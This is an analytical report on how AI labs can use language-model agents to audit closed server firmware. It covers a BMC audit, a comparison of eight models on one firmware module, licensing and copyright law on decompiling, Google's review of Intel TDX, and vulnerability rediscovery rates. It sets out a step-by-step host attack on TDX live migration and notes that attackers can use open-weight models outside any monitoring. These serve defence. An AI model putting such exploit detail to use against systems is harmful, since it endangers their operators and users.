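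Vendors can also obfuscate their code, which means deliberately making it hard to understand. The security company Quarkslab tested a customer's claim, made in early 2026, that language models had made obfuscation useless. It asked agents to recover hidden text from increasingly protected programs and concluded that the customer was wrong, but "not entirely wrong either".

Firmware often includes open-source components, whose source code a lab can read without the vendor's help. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), an agent identified the open-source projects that a firmware image probably contained, looked for flaws in their public source code, and checked whether the firmware had the same code. This method gives a lab some of the advantages of open code, but only for the parts that the vendor didn't write.

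Moore's experience suggests using a specialised tool to look for flaws that are already public. His models found no known flaws in the bundled components when they read the decompiled code. An outside toolchain produced nine candidates, seven of which were known flaws in those components.

### Emulating the device and testing on hardware

Researchers who suspect a flaw after reading the code have to run the firmware to test for it. A free emulator such as QEMU can imitate the device's processor, but the firmware may stop during startup if sensors, network chips or other parts don't respond. Researchers can write small substitutes for these parts, known as shims, that return the responses the firmware needs.

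An auditor can sometimes run part of the firmware without starting the whole system. Moore ran individual programs, such as a vendor's own login page, from 69 of the unpacked file systems. Only six of the images that vendors ship booted completely on an emulated version of a common BMC chip. Those six came from four vendors, and Moore used them to find two login bypasses without having the devices. OpenBMC and some versions of AMI's firmware booted, but HPE's INTEGRITY system did not, so he had to test his suspicions about it on real servers.

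He had nine physical servers, covering five models from two vendors, and on these he proved 15 times that an attacker could run code on the device. The confirmed findings come from 31 vendors, so for most vendors the confirmation must rest on emulation, a close reading of the code, or harmless probes of devices that were already online, all of which are weaker evidence than a test on a physical server.

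Testing on real hardware can also show that a convincing finding is wrong. The agent in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reported blank and constant Bluetooth encryption keys in a device's firmware as a vulnerability. When a person pressed the agent to test the claim, the device's behaviour showed that the report was mistaken. The agent also asked the researchers to buy devices so it could check its findings. An AI lab already has the servers it wants to protect, though it may have to take a few out of service for testing.

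A test on real hardware can also miss a real flaw. HPE's controller loads programs at different memory addresses from those in the decompiled code. When Moore ran his test with the decompiler's addresses, the device didn't crash, restart or record an error. A less careful researcher might have ruled the flaw out, but a test with the corrected addresses showed it was real.

Auditors miss AddressSanitizer most here, because it makes memory errors crash a program but needs the source code. Other tools can partly replace it. Lee and colleagues turned on a Windows setting that stops a program as soon as it misuses certain memory, and Zheng and colleagues used Valgrind, which watches a compiled program for memory errors. But both methods need a program that runs on an ordinary computer or in a good emulator.

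The loss mattered less for BMCs than one might expect, because many of Moore's findings weren't memory errors. They included passwords and keys built into the firmware, forms that let an attacker inject commands, and login systems that failed to track who had logged in. A tester who gets in without a password has confirmed the flaw. Fuzzing, which relies on crashes, did worse. Moore wrote four sets of fuzzing tests for the parts of the firmware reachable without logging in, and none caused a crash.

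### What the runZero audit found

The audit produced 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical and 14 of high severity. Moore drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors and reserved 35 CVE numbers. An attacker would need a valid login to exploit most of the findings, but Moore also found four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, that need no login.

Moore kept four separate counts of the work:

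| Count | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | 620 | Everything the models and researchers wanted to follow up |
| Removed before triage | 210 | Default passwords, shared keys, known flaws and leads already promoted |
| Tracked | 313 | Items with evidence attached, of which 273 were still blocked |
| Confirmed | 123 | Findings with a severity rating |

The audit doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Moore made the counts on different dates, so he warns against subtracting one from another, or dividing 123 by 620 to conclude that a fifth of the leads were real. The audit does show that failure was common, since it produced 396 write-ups of failed experiments along with the confirmed findings.

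Moore lists five examples of false leads, including a suspected overflow that turned out to be harmless and a file of supposedly shared keys that contained nothing secret. Three of the five reached a draft advisory, and two went to a vendor, with caveats. Even careful auditors will send a supplier some reports that turn out to be wrong.

To see how much the findings mattered, Moore scanned management devices on the public internet. An attacker without a password could already get into 2.0% of them using known flaws, and the new findings raised this to 22.9%. In a sample from companies' internal networks, the share rose from 8.3% to 29.2%. In his slides for DEF CON, another security conference, Moore also counts devices with default or weak passwords and reports a smaller rise on the internet, from 8% to 21%.

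runZero has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells products that find exposed devices on a network. Its own summary, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026), includes instructions for finding the affected BMCs with its software. Outsiders can't fully check the findings while runZero withholds the technical details, and reserving a CVE number doesn't mean that a vendor has accepted the report. On the other hand, Moore has published his scanning program, so operators can test their own devices without buying anything from runZero.

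The models processed 38 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, between July 1 and August 2. They wrote only 161 million of these. The rest was material they read again and again as they worked. Moore's breakdown of the total shows how little of the effort went into finding suspicious code:

| Task | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Measuring how many devices were affected | 50% |
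| Materials and notes | 15% |
| Reproducing flaws and emulation | 14% |
| Drafting advisories | 10% |
| Developing exploits | 6% |
| Unpacking and analysis | 5% |

A lab that only wants to protect its own servers could skip most of the internet measurements. But unpacking and analysis would still make up only about a tenth of the remaining work, while reproducing flaws would make up more than a quarter. Models that only get faster at reading code will therefore save a lab less than it might expect.

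### Eight models on one piece of firmware

Moore also gave one module of HPE's iLO 4 firmware to eight models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. He tracked 12 possible problems and checked each one line by line against the decompiled code.

| Models that found the problem | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| All eight | 6 |
| Seven | 2 |
| Five | 1 |
| Three | 1 |
| One | 2 |

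The eight models found an average of nine of the 12 problems each. All eight found the same six, including the password weakness that has been public since 2013, which they may have recognised from their training data. The list contains only problems that at least one model found, so the comparison can't show what all eight missed. It also covers only one module, and other firmware could give quite different results.

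Moore recommends running several models on the same file and counting how many agree, because agreement filters out noise. Some of the noise is subtle, and his chart separately marks models that exaggerated a problem and models that described a safety check the code doesn't contain. But a lab that ignored everything only one model reported would have missed two of the 12 problems here. It makes more sense to check the reports with the most agreement first, and the rest later if there is time.

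### What this means for a lab and for an attacker

A lab can audit firmware without the source code, though Childs was right that having it makes the work easier. Moore's company is far smaller than an AI lab, yet his audit covered firmware from most of the vendors he tried, without their help. Other companies are automating the same work. ByteDance SE Lab's *Volcano Engine Unveils Agent Miner and BoardSentinel at Black Hat Asia 2026* (2026) reports that ByteDance's cloud business presented BoardSentinel, a system for analysing BMC firmware.

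The evidence is strongest for BMCs, which often run Linux and have login pages that researchers can test. It is weaker for firmware in GPUs, network cards and processor security modules. Much of that code runs on small, specialised processors, so auditing it is more likely to resemble Moore's difficult work on HPE's controller than his easier work on Linux images. His audit included the management controller of NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network processor used in data centres, but that controller's firmware is quite different from the firmware inside a GPU.

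Moore published tools for testing the same BMC protocol in 2013, so he already knew where to look and could tell when a model was wrong. A lab would need to hire people with similar experience, and there aren't many of them.

An attacker can do nearly everything Moore did. The firmware images were available to outsiders, the main tools are free, and half of the problems in the iLO module were detectable by all eight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so an attacker can run them where no company can monitor the work or refuse to help. Attackers can also buy a used server for testing. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a lab has to find as many as it can and get each of them fixed.

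The lab does have some advantages. It may have stronger models than the public does, and it has many more servers to test on. It is also a large customer of the companies that wrote the firmware, so it can ask them for the source code.

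## Permission, source code and cooperation from the vendor

A lab can work with a vendor in other ways besides asking for the source code. This table lists the arrangements from the least cooperative to the most open.

| What the vendor does | What this adds to an audit | What the lab still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids analysis | Nothing, and decompiling becomes a legal risk | Source code, help and a safe way to report flaws |
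| Accepts reports | Someone who can confirm a flaw and fix it | Source code and documentation |
| Shares source code under an agreement | Readable code, and often engineers who answer questions | Usually the right to publish the code or install its own fix |
| Audits its own code with a lab's model | A search by people who have the source, the test equipment and the power to fix flaws | A view of what the audit found and missed |
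| Publishes the code | A search by anyone, at any time | Sometimes the ability to install a repaired version |

A vendor may treat its components differently, so a lab has to ask about each one separately. NVIDIA, for example, forbids customers to decompile its binaries, but it publishes its driver's kernel modules and has joined an Anthropic programme for auditing its own code.

### NVIDIA's driver licence

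The November 2023 version of NVIDIA's driver licence bars users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling anything NVIDIA supplies as a binary. Users may also run the firmware only on NVIDIA hardware and may not translate it into another language or architecture. A decompiler translates machine code into a programming language, so using one on the firmware appears to break the bans on both decompiling and translation. Running the firmware in an emulator on an ordinary server probably breaks the hardware rule.

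Users also may not modify a binary or bypass its encryption. If they break any term, the licence ends automatically, and they have to stop using the software and destroy every copy. A lab that trains on NVIDIA GPUs can't use them without the driver. NVIDIA seems unlikely to cut off a large customer for reporting a flaw, but the lab would be relying on NVIDIA's goodwill.

NVIDIA's audit of AMI's BMC firmware shows why such audits are useful, but NVIDIA's licence forbids customers to audit NVIDIA's binaries in the same way. Attackers can ignore the licence, so the ban mostly slows down defenders.

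Some of NVIDIA's other terms are less strict. The terms that the cloud provider STACKIT passes on to its customers ban reverse engineering except where the law specifically requires it to be allowed (NVIDIA, 2024), an exception that the driver licence lacks. A large lab may also have negotiated different terms with NVIDIA.

### Good-faith research under US copyright law

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally makes it illegal to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Encryption on a firmware image can be such a measure. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, and the current set, published in the Federal Register (2024), includes one for good-faith security research.

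To qualify, a researcher must have lawfully acquired the device that runs the program, or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The researcher must act only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, in a setting designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that class of device, or the people who use it, safer. A lab that decrypts the firmware of a server it owns and reports the flaws to the vendor fits this description well. A lab that keeps the flaws secret and protects only itself fits less clearly, although it could argue that it is one of the device's users.

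The exemption covers only getting around the protection. It is no defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It also doesn't override a contract, so a lab could meet every condition and still breach its licence. A lab may not need the exemption for an unencrypted image, and most of the BMC images in Moore's audit were unencrypted.

The current exemption runs until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research among the renewals requested in 2026. On October 28, the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The renewed exemptions would last until October 2030.

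### Decompiling under EU law

EU law deals with decompiling directly. Only the copyright holder may copy or translate a program, and decompiling involves both, but there are three exceptions that matter here:

- Someone with the right to use a program may observe, study and test it while running it in the ways they are entitled to. A contract can't take this right away.
- They may decompile it if that is the only way to make another program work with it. They can't use what they learn for any other purpose.
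- A lawful purchaser may copy and translate the program where this is necessary to use it as intended, including to correct errors.

The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the exception for errors in *Top System v Belgium* (2021). SELOR, the Belgian government's recruitment office, used applications written by Top System. When some of them stopped working properly, SELOR decompiled part of the software to disable a defective function. Top System sued, arguing that the law allowed decompiling without permission only to make programs work together. The Court held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it operates.

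This is of limited help to a lab. The Court defined an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction and affects its intended use. A lab could argue that a BMC isn't working as intended if it lets strangers log in. But many security flaws cause no trouble until someone attacks, and the Court didn't consider them. SELOR also knew what was broken before it decompiled anything, whereas an auditor decompiles a program to find out whether anything is wrong. The Court allowed decompiling only to the extent necessary to make a correction. And if the device accepts only firmware signed by the vendor, the lab can't install its own correction.

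A contract can further narrow the right to decompile by having the vendor correct errors, though it can't rule out every way of correcting them. The purchaser can't distribute the decompiled code or use it for anything except correcting errors, and has no right to decompile if the source code is lawfully available. The ruling concerned a 1991 directive that the EU has since replaced, but the relevant rules are substantively the same, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021).

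In the EU, a lab has a stronger legal position when it tests firmware running on its own servers than when it decompiles a whole image to look for unknown flaws. It might still have to make its case in the US, because NVIDIA's driver licence falls under Delaware law and requires arbitration in California for most disputes. Written permission from the vendor would avoid most of these problems in both the US and the EU.

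### Google's review of Intel TDX

Google's work with Intel is the best-documented case of a customer using a language model to audit a supplier's firmware with the supplier's help. The work focused on the module for TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP. The TDX module is the firmware that keeps the hypervisor out of a protected virtual machine. A lab that runs a model in a rented TDX virtual machine relies on this module to protect the weights from anyone who controls the host, including an intruder.

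Google rents out such machines and has twice reviewed the module with Intel's help. Google Project Zero and Google Cloud examined version 1.0 before its release and found 10 vulnerabilities, and Intel fixed them all before the products came out. The results appeared in 2023.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the second review, which covered version 1.5. This version can move a protected virtual machine to another server while it runs (live migration) and can divide a protected machine into several smaller ones. These features added 34,862 lines of code.

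The review took five months in 2025. Intel provided source code and documentation, and its engineers answered technical questions and passed the findings to the people who could fix them. Google's team also had a server that could run TDX, which it had lacked the first time. The researchers wrote tools for calling the module's functions directly, so they could try unusual sequences and build working exploits.

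They found five vulnerabilities. They also reported 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements, according to Intel's account of the project, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026). Intel had fixed all five vulnerabilities by the time the two companies published the results on February 10, 2026, but left some of the lesser items for later releases.

The most serious vulnerability, rated 7.9 out of 10, let a malicious host take over a virtual machine during migration. The attack works like this:

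1. The host starts importing a protected virtual machine. The module checks that debugging is off, because the host can read all the memory of a machine in debug mode.
2. The host interrupts the import, which the module allows so that the server can deal with other work.
3. During the pause, the host calls the function that sets up a new virtual machine. It asks for debugging to be on and deliberately makes another setting invalid.
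4. The function turns debugging on, reaches the invalid setting and stops with an error. It doesn't turn debugging off again.
5. The host resumes the import. The module doesn't repeat its earlier check, so the virtual machine arrives in debug mode.

The host can then read the virtual machine's memory and the key that protects its data during migration. Nothing crashes, so a test that detects only crashes would have missed the flaw. Intel fixed it by blocking the setup function once an import has begun. Google had never turned on live migration for its customers' protected machines, so the flaw had not exposed them.

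Another vulnerability, rated 4.4, let an attacker read up to eight kilobytes of the module's own memory. The other three, each rated 4.1, came from the search that Google's team ran with its Gemini model.

### What Gemini contributed

The three flaws that Gemini helped find are Spectre flaws. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and continues before the check finishes. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction, making the processor read memory that the check was supposed to protect. The processor then discards the result, but leaves traces that can reveal the data. Developers can prevent this by adding an instruction that makes the processor wait, but they first have to find each vulnerable place in the code.

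Swidowski and colleagues gave Gemini a description of the pattern and asked it to examine 97 of the module's functions, one at a time. The search took about five hours and produced around 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates. Many others described loops that would be hard to exploit, or memory that the attacker could already read. The researchers spent about three days sorting the reports and ended up with 16 places in the code:

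| Result | Number of places |
|---|---|
| Real, but Intel had already protected them | 9 |
| New, and Intel agreed that they affected security | 5 |
| Not exploitable on current processors | 2 |

Intel traced the five new places to three underlying causes and assigned a CVE number to each. Gemini also found nine places that Intel had already protected, which shows that the model could recognise the pattern.

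The team also asked Gemini to look for memory errors and logic errors, with less success. Its reports often seemed accurate, and its mistakes resembled those of human reviewers, so checking the reports took a long time. It sometimes overlooked a safety check on the line before the code it flagged. The researchers found that it rarely reversed a judgment within a conversation, so they had a fresh session judge each report. Gemini was more useful for following up a lead a person had found. When the researchers noticed a mistake in one of the module's short assembly-language functions, it helped them find similar mistakes in others.

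Swidowski and colleagues don't credit the model they used, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with either of the two highest-rated vulnerabilities. The module's source code alone was slightly larger than the million or so tokens the model could take in at once, so they had to cut the code into pieces and leave out much of the hardware documentation. They also did most of the Gemini work before their testing tools were ready, so the model couldn't test the possible flaws it found. Mythos Preview has since built exploits for other software without human help, so a lab repeating the review today could expect a model to contribute more.

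It is hard to say how much Intel's cooperation added. According to Valamehr, the version under review was already public, so an outsider could have run the same Gemini search. But Intel also gave Google an early copy of an update, which contained a few weaknesses that the public version did not. Its engineers could also answer questions about the hardware. When an exploit for one of the two harmless places failed, Intel confirmed that the processor stops running ahead at that point, so the researchers knew the fault wasn't in their test.

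Even with a vendor's cooperation, a review can leave out a critical component. Swidowski and colleagues didn't review MCHECK, which they describe as undocumented, closed and complex, because its source code wasn't available. TDX depends on MCHECK to verify that the processor and its protected memory are set up correctly.

The review also didn't find everything. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed several more flaws in TDX firmware, some of which could let a malicious host decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The bulletin doesn't specify who found them or whether they were in code Google had reviewed. Microsoft had also examined version 1.5 with Intel and found other vulnerabilities. A lab should plan to repeat its audits, even when the vendor helps.

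### When the vendor runs the audit

A lab can also give the vendor access to its model. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, lets selected organisations search their own code with Anthropic's models, and NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco were among the first partners. By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of them maintain code that others rely on. Hardware was one of the industries the first group had not covered well.

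A vendor that audits its own firmware avoids most of the difficulties of auditing closed firmware. It has the source code, hardware to test on, and engineers who know what the code is meant to do. With the source, it can usually recompile a program with tools like AddressSanitizer. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and it can sign and release the fix. The fix also protects every customer who installs it, including labs that could never have audited the firmware themselves.

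The main disadvantage of leaving the search to the vendor is that the lab may learn very little. A vendor could search only its newest products, or find a flaw and take a year to fix it without telling the lab. In the meantime, the lab wouldn't know to cut the vulnerable device off from its network, which it could have done the same day if it had found the flaw itself.

The public results don't yet show how well this works for firmware. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 flaws combines all partners and all kinds of code, and the announcement doesn't attribute any of them to a hardware maker. Cloudflare, another partner, has published detailed figures, but for its own repositories. NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco are taking part, which is evidence that hardware companies want to use these models but not that their firmware has become safer.

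Oxide, a company that builds servers, publishes all the software it writes and joined Glasswing in July 2026. Spring (2026) writes in *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the company is running Claude Mythos 5 on its code, from the firmware up to the network software. The announcement doesn't report any findings. But because the code is public, a customer could run a different model on it and compare the results, which isn't possible when only the vendor has the source.

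Oxide still depends on other companies' chips, and publishing its own code doesn't open the code inside them. It found a gap in the security features of one such chip, made by NXP. A lab that bought only from open vendors would still have some closed components, though fewer.

### Owners, buyers and renters

A vendor has more reason to help some customers than others, and a cloud company that owns its servers is in the strongest position. Google buys processors in large numbers, employs its own firmware researchers and can install an update across its fleet. When it announced the new TDX flaws in August 2026, it had already applied the fixes to its servers. It had done the same in February 2025 with a flaw its researchers had found in AMD processors. Google also develops frontier models, so it can combine these advantages with its own AI.

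A lab that buys its servers can take one out of service and test it, and US law treats the server as a lawfully acquired device. The lab can also make a large order depend on the vendor's cooperation. But its contract may be with the server maker, while the flaw is in firmware from a chip company or a BMC supplier. The lab then has to persuade the server maker to put pressure on the company that supplied the firmware.

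A lab that rents computers from a cloud provider has the least control. It may never see the firmware, and the provider decides when to update it. The US exemption requires permission from the computer's owner or operator if the researcher hasn't acquired the device, so a renter would be wise to get the provider's agreement before testing. The chip maker's terms still apply to a lab that rents. NVIDIA's (2018) licence for data centre drivers that come inside a cloud provider's virtual machine image binds the customer directly to NVIDIA.

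Renters can get some information through attestation, in which the processor produces a signed report on the firmware that protects a virtual machine. After the AMD flaw in 2025, Google told customers which version numbers to look for in that report. With TDX, however, a virtual machine gets no notice when the firmware beneath it changes, so nothing signals that a new report is needed. Swidowski and colleagues conclude that customers have to trust the cloud provider to install updates promptly. Attestation also doesn't show whether the version that is running has flaws.

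A lab that rents servers could buy one of the same model and audit it. This would work best for standard firmware, since a large cloud provider may run its own modified version. The lab would still need the provider to install any fix.

### What a purchase contract can require

A lab has the most influence before it signs an order. NVIDIA's driver licence shows what it might need to change:

| Standard term | What a lab could ask for |
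|---|---|
| No decompiling of binaries | Written permission for security testing, including with AI models |
| No duty to provide support or updates without a separate agreement | Deadlines for answering reports and fixing serious flaws |
| No duty to keep customers' suggestions or fixes confidential | Secrecy for reports until a fix is available |
| Extra terms in a purchase order have no effect | An amendment to the licence signed by both companies |

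A lab would gain nothing by simply writing a right to decompile into its purchase order, because the licence makes such terms void (last row of the table).

A lab could also ask for the source code, though a vendor may refuse to protect its trade secrets or code licensed from someone else. Both sides may find it easier to have an outside company read the code and report the results. Large data centre operators have already commissioned such audits, but Microsoft notes that the assurances usually stayed with the operator that commissioned them, so smaller customers didn't benefit.

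Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project, a non-profit that develops shared data centre designs, to create S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a common process for reviewing device security that began in 2023. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* covers the firmware in devices such as processors, GPUs, network controllers and drives. An approved security company reviews the device and signs a statement about it. The Open Compute Project makes a short report available alongside the device in its online marketplace, so one audit can serve many customers.

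NCC Group, an approved reviewer, has published a S.A.F.E. review of firmware for Caliptra, a security component built into data centre chips. Caliptra's designers publish its code, so a lab can also inspect it directly. S.A.F.E. would help a lab more with closed firmware, where the short report may be the only outside evidence it can get.

A device can't pass or fail an OCP S.A.F.E. review. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) explain in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that the framework only assures customers that someone carried out a review in a standard way. A device with serious unfixed flaws could therefore satisfy a contract that only required a S.A.F.E. review. A lab would do better to also require the full findings, a date for fixing each serious one, and a new review after major firmware changes. It could also ask the reviewer to run several AI models on the source code, since each model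 tends to miss flaws that others find.

A lab that rents its servers can't demand this from the chip maker directly, but it can write similar terms into its cloud contract. The provider could promise to buy only reviewed devices, to tell the lab which firmware versions they run and to warn it about unfixed flaws. But the provider may be unable to keep the last promise if its agreements with vendors require it to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready.

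## Finding a flaw before the attacker does

Keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has a fix protects customers only if no attacker finds it in the meantime. An audit likewise helps a lab only if it finds the flaw before an attacker uses it, since finding the flaw does little good once the attacker has copied a model's weights.

### Three meanings of "first"

A lab can beat an attacker to a flaw by learning of it before anyone else, by finding it before an attacker has a working exploit, or by closing it off before an attacker uses it on the lab's own machines. Closing it off in time can prevent the theft of the lab's model weights even if attackers had built an exploit before the lab learned of the flaw.

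CVE-2025-6965, the SQLite flaw that Google announced in July 2025, shows why the distinction matters. Google described it as a critical flaw that only threat actors knew about. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence group had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw it was. The group passed its clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw.

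| Meaning of "first" | Did Google come first with CVE-2025-6965? |
|---|---|
| Before anyone else knew of the flaw | No, attackers already knew |
| Before an attacker had a working exploit | Unclear, though attackers were preparing one |
| Before an attacker used it | Yes, by Google's account |

Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the clues were, so outsiders can't check its account. If the account is accurate, the attackers found the flaw first, but Google still stopped the attack. It had clues from its own threat intelligence, which most auditors lack. A lab without that intelligence would have had to find the flaw without those clues.

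An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it quickly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of exploits from 2002 to 2016, found that human developers took a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into a fully working exploit. Mythos Preview has since built some exploits without help, so a lab can't count on having even three weeks.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

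Rediscovery means that two parties independently find the same flaw. An audit's value depends largely on how often this happens, because fixing a flaw can prevent attacks only if attackers already know about it or would have found it later. Frequent rediscovery makes a lab's findings more valuable but gives the lab less time to act on them.

Governments face a similar question when they decide whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying. To help answer it, Ablon and Bogart studied the records of a private research group, which they call BUSBY and treat as a stand-in for a state's hackers. The records covered more than 200 exploits, and over half of the flaws behind them were still unknown to the public.

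In slides for the Black Hat conference, Ablon explains how the study measured rediscovery. The researchers picked a period, such as a year, and counted how many of BUSBY's flaws other people had found and published by the end of it. They then removed those flaws, added BUSBY's new ones and repeated the count for the next period. The rediscovery rate is the median across all the periods:

| Length of period | Share of BUSBY's flaws that others found and published |
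|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| One year | 5.7% |
| All 14 years | 40% |

The flaws and their exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones, according to The Intercept (2017).

These figures suggest that an attacker can often keep a good exploit for years. But the study counts a rediscovery only if the second finder made the flaw public. If a rival state had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the study would still have counted the flaw as undiscovered. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would have been better.

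In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher rates with a different method. They collected more than 2,600 vulnerability records, nearly all of high or critical severity, and looked for flaws that at least two parties had reported. Overall, 12.7% of the records had a duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, it was about 3.5%, but that figure comes from only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

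For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. The true rediscovery rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public.

The two studies differ partly because they compare different groups. RAND compared one secret collection of flaws with those known to the public. Herr and colleagues compared people who all reported flaws in the same popular products and often used similar tools. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if Google's automated fuzzers and an outside researcher both found it, since attackers can run fuzzers too. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI models, which anyone can use to search the same code.

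Neither study measures how many of a lab's findings a hostile state also holds, which is what the lab most needs to know. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency gives a hint. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already appeared in other people's attacks. That would be a rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues advise scepticism because nobody outside the agency knows how much of its collection leaked.

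### Duplicate reports since AI tools spread

Software maintainers have recently reported that separate groups are finding the same flaws more often. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, when the finder and the developers keep a flaw secret. He was supporting another contributor, who argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

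A month later, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the open-source file-sharing program Samba, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. The invalid reports had so far all been different from each other, which suggests that the models converge on real flaws and not just on the same mistakes.

A third is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7%, but it is one developer's impression of one project. Part of the increase could also come from more people looking for flaws, whatever tools they use. OpenAI's finding that 37% of the reports in its internal audit were duplicates isn't evidence either way, because the duplicates came from repeated searches within one company, not from rivals.

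Firmware attracts fewer researchers than Samba, so duplicate reports may be rarer. But in the runZero audit, all eight models found the same six of the 12 problems in HPE's firmware. A lab should assume that attackers can find flaws like these whenever they look.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Even if a lab and an attacker search the same code, fixing what the lab finds may not help much if the attacker can easily find something else. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made this argument in 2004. When a researcher reports a flaw, the vendor publishes a fix, and the fix tells every attacker about the flaw while many machines are still vulnerable. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may never be an attack. Rescorla concluded that disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

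p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. C_private is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and C_public is the cost of attacks after the flaw becomes public. If the two costs are equal, p has to be more than one half.

Rescorla then tried to estimate p from the rate at which people found flaws. If a program contained few flaws, finding and fixing them should make new ones harder to find. He examined 1,391 flaws, grouping many of them by the faulty software's release year, and the rate of discovery clearly declined only for software released in 1999. Even when he used the data in a way that exaggerated the decline, half of the flaws remained undiscovered after about two and a half years. He couldn't rule out that the supply of flaws was effectively endless, in which case an attacker would be very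 unlikely to find any particular flaw that someone else had already found.

That estimate depends on people finding flaws in random order. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, two researchers are likely to find the same easy ones. Rescorla acknowledged that this was probably true of some flaws. Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that rediscovery was too common to ignore. He found that Microsoft credited more than one finder just under 8% of the time between 2002 and 2004.

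Later studies also found evidence that the supply of flaws shrinks. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found that people reported fewer flaws in its oldest code over time. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable, though newer developers weren't necessarily writing safer code.

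AI models later found many more flaws in the same two programs. Mythos Preview found several dozen in OpenBSD. Claude Opus 4.6 produced its 112 reports on Firefox in two weeks, after scanning about 6,000 files, according to HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. The earlier studies could still be right about what people were likely to find with the methods of the time. Ozment had warned that a new search technique can cause a sudden jump in discoveries. A lab should therefore repeat its audits when a much better model comes out, even if the last audit had stopped finding anything.

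A lab also weighs the harms differently from society as a whole. It can install a public fix quickly, so C_public is low for the lab, but it could lose its weights in a secret attack. If the harm from a secret attack is 99 times C_public, disclosure is the better choice once p exceeds 1%. RAND's rate of 5.7% a year is above that threshold.

The size of the code matters too. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, cited a rule of thumb in response to Rescorla: ordinary commercial code has about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a million lines would contain more than 300. A lab can't expect to find them all, but it might find nearly all of those in a small component that an attacker has to get through, such as a BMC's login system.

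### What an incomplete audit leaves behind

Suppose an attacker has five flaws, any one of which is enough to reach the weights. The lab finds and removes each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It removes all five with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the attacker has about a 67% chance of keeping at least one way in. To reduce that chance to 10%, the lab would have to remove each flaw with a probability of almost 98%.

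Now suppose the attack needs three particular flaws together. One might get the attacker into the BMC, another from the BMC into the server, and the last past the protection around the model's memory. The lab can stop the attack by removing any one of them, so the attack still works only if all three survive the same audit, which has probability 0.2^3, or 0.8%. An audit is therefore much more useful on a system with several layers of defence.

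This advantage shrinks if the attacker has spare flaws for each step. With five interchangeable flaws for each of the three steps, the attacker still has a complete route about 30% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that missing one flaw doesn't make the lab more likely to miss another. But a model that is bad at recognising one kind of flaw may miss several of that kind. Ozment's *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* criticises earlier statistical work for treating discoveries as independent. The table shows the results under other assumptions. The lab's average success rate is 80% in every row except the last.

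| Assumption | Attacker keeps at least one of five flaws | Attacker keeps all three flaws needed |
|---|---|---|
| The lab finds each flaw independently | 67% | 0.8% |
| The lab's success rate is equally likely to be 95% or 65% | 56% | 2% |
| The lab finds all the flaws or none | 20% | 20% |
| The lab finds only 30% of the attacker's flaws, independently | 99.8% | 34% |

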